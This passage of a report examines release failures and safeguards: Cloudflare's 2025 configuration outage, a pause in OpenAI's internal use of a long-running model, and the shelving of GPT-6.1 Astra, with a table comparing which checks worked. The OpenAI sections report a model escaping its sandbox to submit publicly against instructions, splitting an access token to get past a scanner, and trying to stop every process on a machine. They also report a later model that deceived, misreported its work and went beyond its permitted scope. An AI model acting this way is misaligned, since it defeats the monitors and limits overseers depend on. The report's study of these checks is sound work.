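Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change to its database gradually, but this did not limit the damage, because each file the query produced went to the entire network. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database. Traffic therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which confused the diagnosis and led the team to initially suspect an attack.

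An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors in Cloudflare's timeline. Engineers took almost three more hours to establish that the file was the problem and stop new versions of it, which they did at 14:24. They then installed an old file by hand. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and recovery was complete at 17:06.

Cloudflare already released its ordinary software in stages. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), each release went first to employees, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free plan, and an automated system could reverse it at any stage. Configuration changes skipped this process and could reach 90% of servers within seconds.

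Staged distribution would probably have contained the crash. The newer software failed as soon as it loaded the bad file, so trying the file on a few servers for a minute or two should have revealed the fault. The stages would have to be that short, because a bot-detection update that takes a week to arrive is little use against a new attack. Every file would also have to go through them, because restoring an old file helps only until the next bad one arrives. The silent failure on the older software required a different check, such as comparing the spread of bot scores before and after the update. Counting the features in the file before distributing it would have been simpler than any canary and would have exposed no one to the fault.

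Cloudflare's first list of remedies included treating its own configuration files as cautiously as files from users, and adding more switches to disable a feature everywhere. Before Cloudflare finished this work, another instant configuration change on 5 December interrupted traffic for 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had made the change urgently to protect customers from a software vulnerability. People are most likely to skip a staged rollout in an emergency, so the release process needs a fast route that still includes a brief canary.

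Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that it had finished the work. *Code Orange* (2026) describes Snapstone, a system that releases configuration in stages, monitors the results and reverses bad changes automatically. Servers that can't read a new file now keep using the old one. If there is no old file, they let traffic through without the check. Cloudflare says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible for a crash, but it is the company's own estimate. Cloudflare also says only that most internal configuration changes now roll out progressively.

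During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. Cloudflare later created backup access for 18 key services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 people. Similarly, the support assistant's engineers should be able to restore the old prompt even when the systems that normally deploy it are down.

### A pause during internal use at OpenAI

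*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release inside OpenAI that year. The model could work unsupervised for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During monitored use it failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not covered, and OpenAI paused access.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit publicly on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and submitted its result there. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the same barrier.

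OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the disclosure, which happened to be harmless. Other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked it because its code contained an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them at runtime. OpenAI uses this case to argue that a monitor should consider a whole series of actions, because each step can look acceptable by itself. The case is also a reason to keep a hidden gate's answers out of the candidate's reach instead of relying on a scanner.

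OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. Some operators would give a higher rating to one of these, a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, which failed only because it timed out.

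The replay was also closer to a development test than a hidden one, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like those it replayed. Better evidence is that it saw no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored limited access. But the company itself ran the tests, graded the misses and decided to resume. In its post, OpenAI does not report how many people used the model or how often the model misbehaved, and it names no outside reviewer, so readers have to trust its account of the pause and the repair.

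### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned public release in October 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI said the model had failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

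Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it had also helped the long-running model escape its sandbox. OpenAI had recently reported that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra thus became more persistent but worse at staying within scope, the kind of loss that a limit on protected capabilities is meant to block.

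In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations of deception mostly tracked progress and did not block launches. Seventeen months later, deception contributed to the company's decision to cancel a major release. This fits the change OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o rollback, though neither Jain's published remarks nor the press reports connect the two.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's report did not name. Without the evaluations' names, scores and pass marks, outsiders can't tell whether the model broke a rule that OpenAI had set beforehand or whether managers weighed the results afterwards. Jain's comment that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" fits either explanation. An outside gate holder could have confirmed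 which it was without publishing the test cases.

No one can say how much harm the cancellation prevented, because no users received the model. If the tests were too strict, OpenAI gave up a useful product for little benefit. Keeping a model from the public also does not make it safe to run internally. Free Press Journal notes that since July two other OpenAI models have escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for developers.

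### The incidents by check

The table sorts the checks in each incident by how they performed. The last column counts from the first exposure to the main repair.

| Incident | Missed the fault | Absent | Worked | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Offline evaluations, small A/B test | Sycophancy test | Expert testers gave a vague warning, which OpenAI overruled; monitoring after full release | Up to 5 days |
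| Claude servers, 2025 | Benchmarks, spot checks, canary groups | Continuous quality tests on live servers | User reports, after weeks | 8 to 44 days |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Software tests, evaluations, staff use | Tests of sessions left idle | User reports; ablation tests after the complaints | 4 to 34 days |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | None reported | Limit on file size before distribution; staged configuration | Automated error detection within minutes; restoring the old file | 3 hours |
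| Long-running OpenAI model, 2026 | Evaluations before deployment | Monitoring of whole series of actions | Limited internal use | Not published |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | None reported | Published results that outsiders could check | Internal safety evaluations | No public release |

Few of these incidents involve an automatic prompt or agent optimiser. GPT-4o's training comes closest, since it adjusted the model's weights to increase a reward that included user ratings. Cloudflare's system generated its file automatically but did not search for a version with a higher score. None of the reports describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a prompt and kept the best result, so the direct evidence on such programs comes from Wahi's account and the experiments described earlier.

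The cases are also heavily biased towards failures. Companies usually publish a detailed report only after users notice something wrong. If a canary stops a bad prompt at 1% of traffic, engineers roll it back and few people outside the company hear about it. Faults that nobody noticed are missing too. These six incidents therefore can't show how often gates or canaries fail, or whether companies that use them have fewer bad releases. Both examples of a check stopping a model come from one company's account of its own decisions.

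Individual cases can still disprove a general claim. Users in a small test preferred the GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew days later for harming users. The change that caused the Claude Code bug passed several kinds of software test, none of which included the situation that triggers the bug.

Cloudflare's automated test found a crash in minutes, while Anthropic took weeks to trace the cause of a decline in answer quality. Faster rollback would have saved Anthropic little of that time, because engineers first had to establish that something was wrong and which change had caused it. An automatic optimiser could make that diagnosis harder by releasing many small changes close together.
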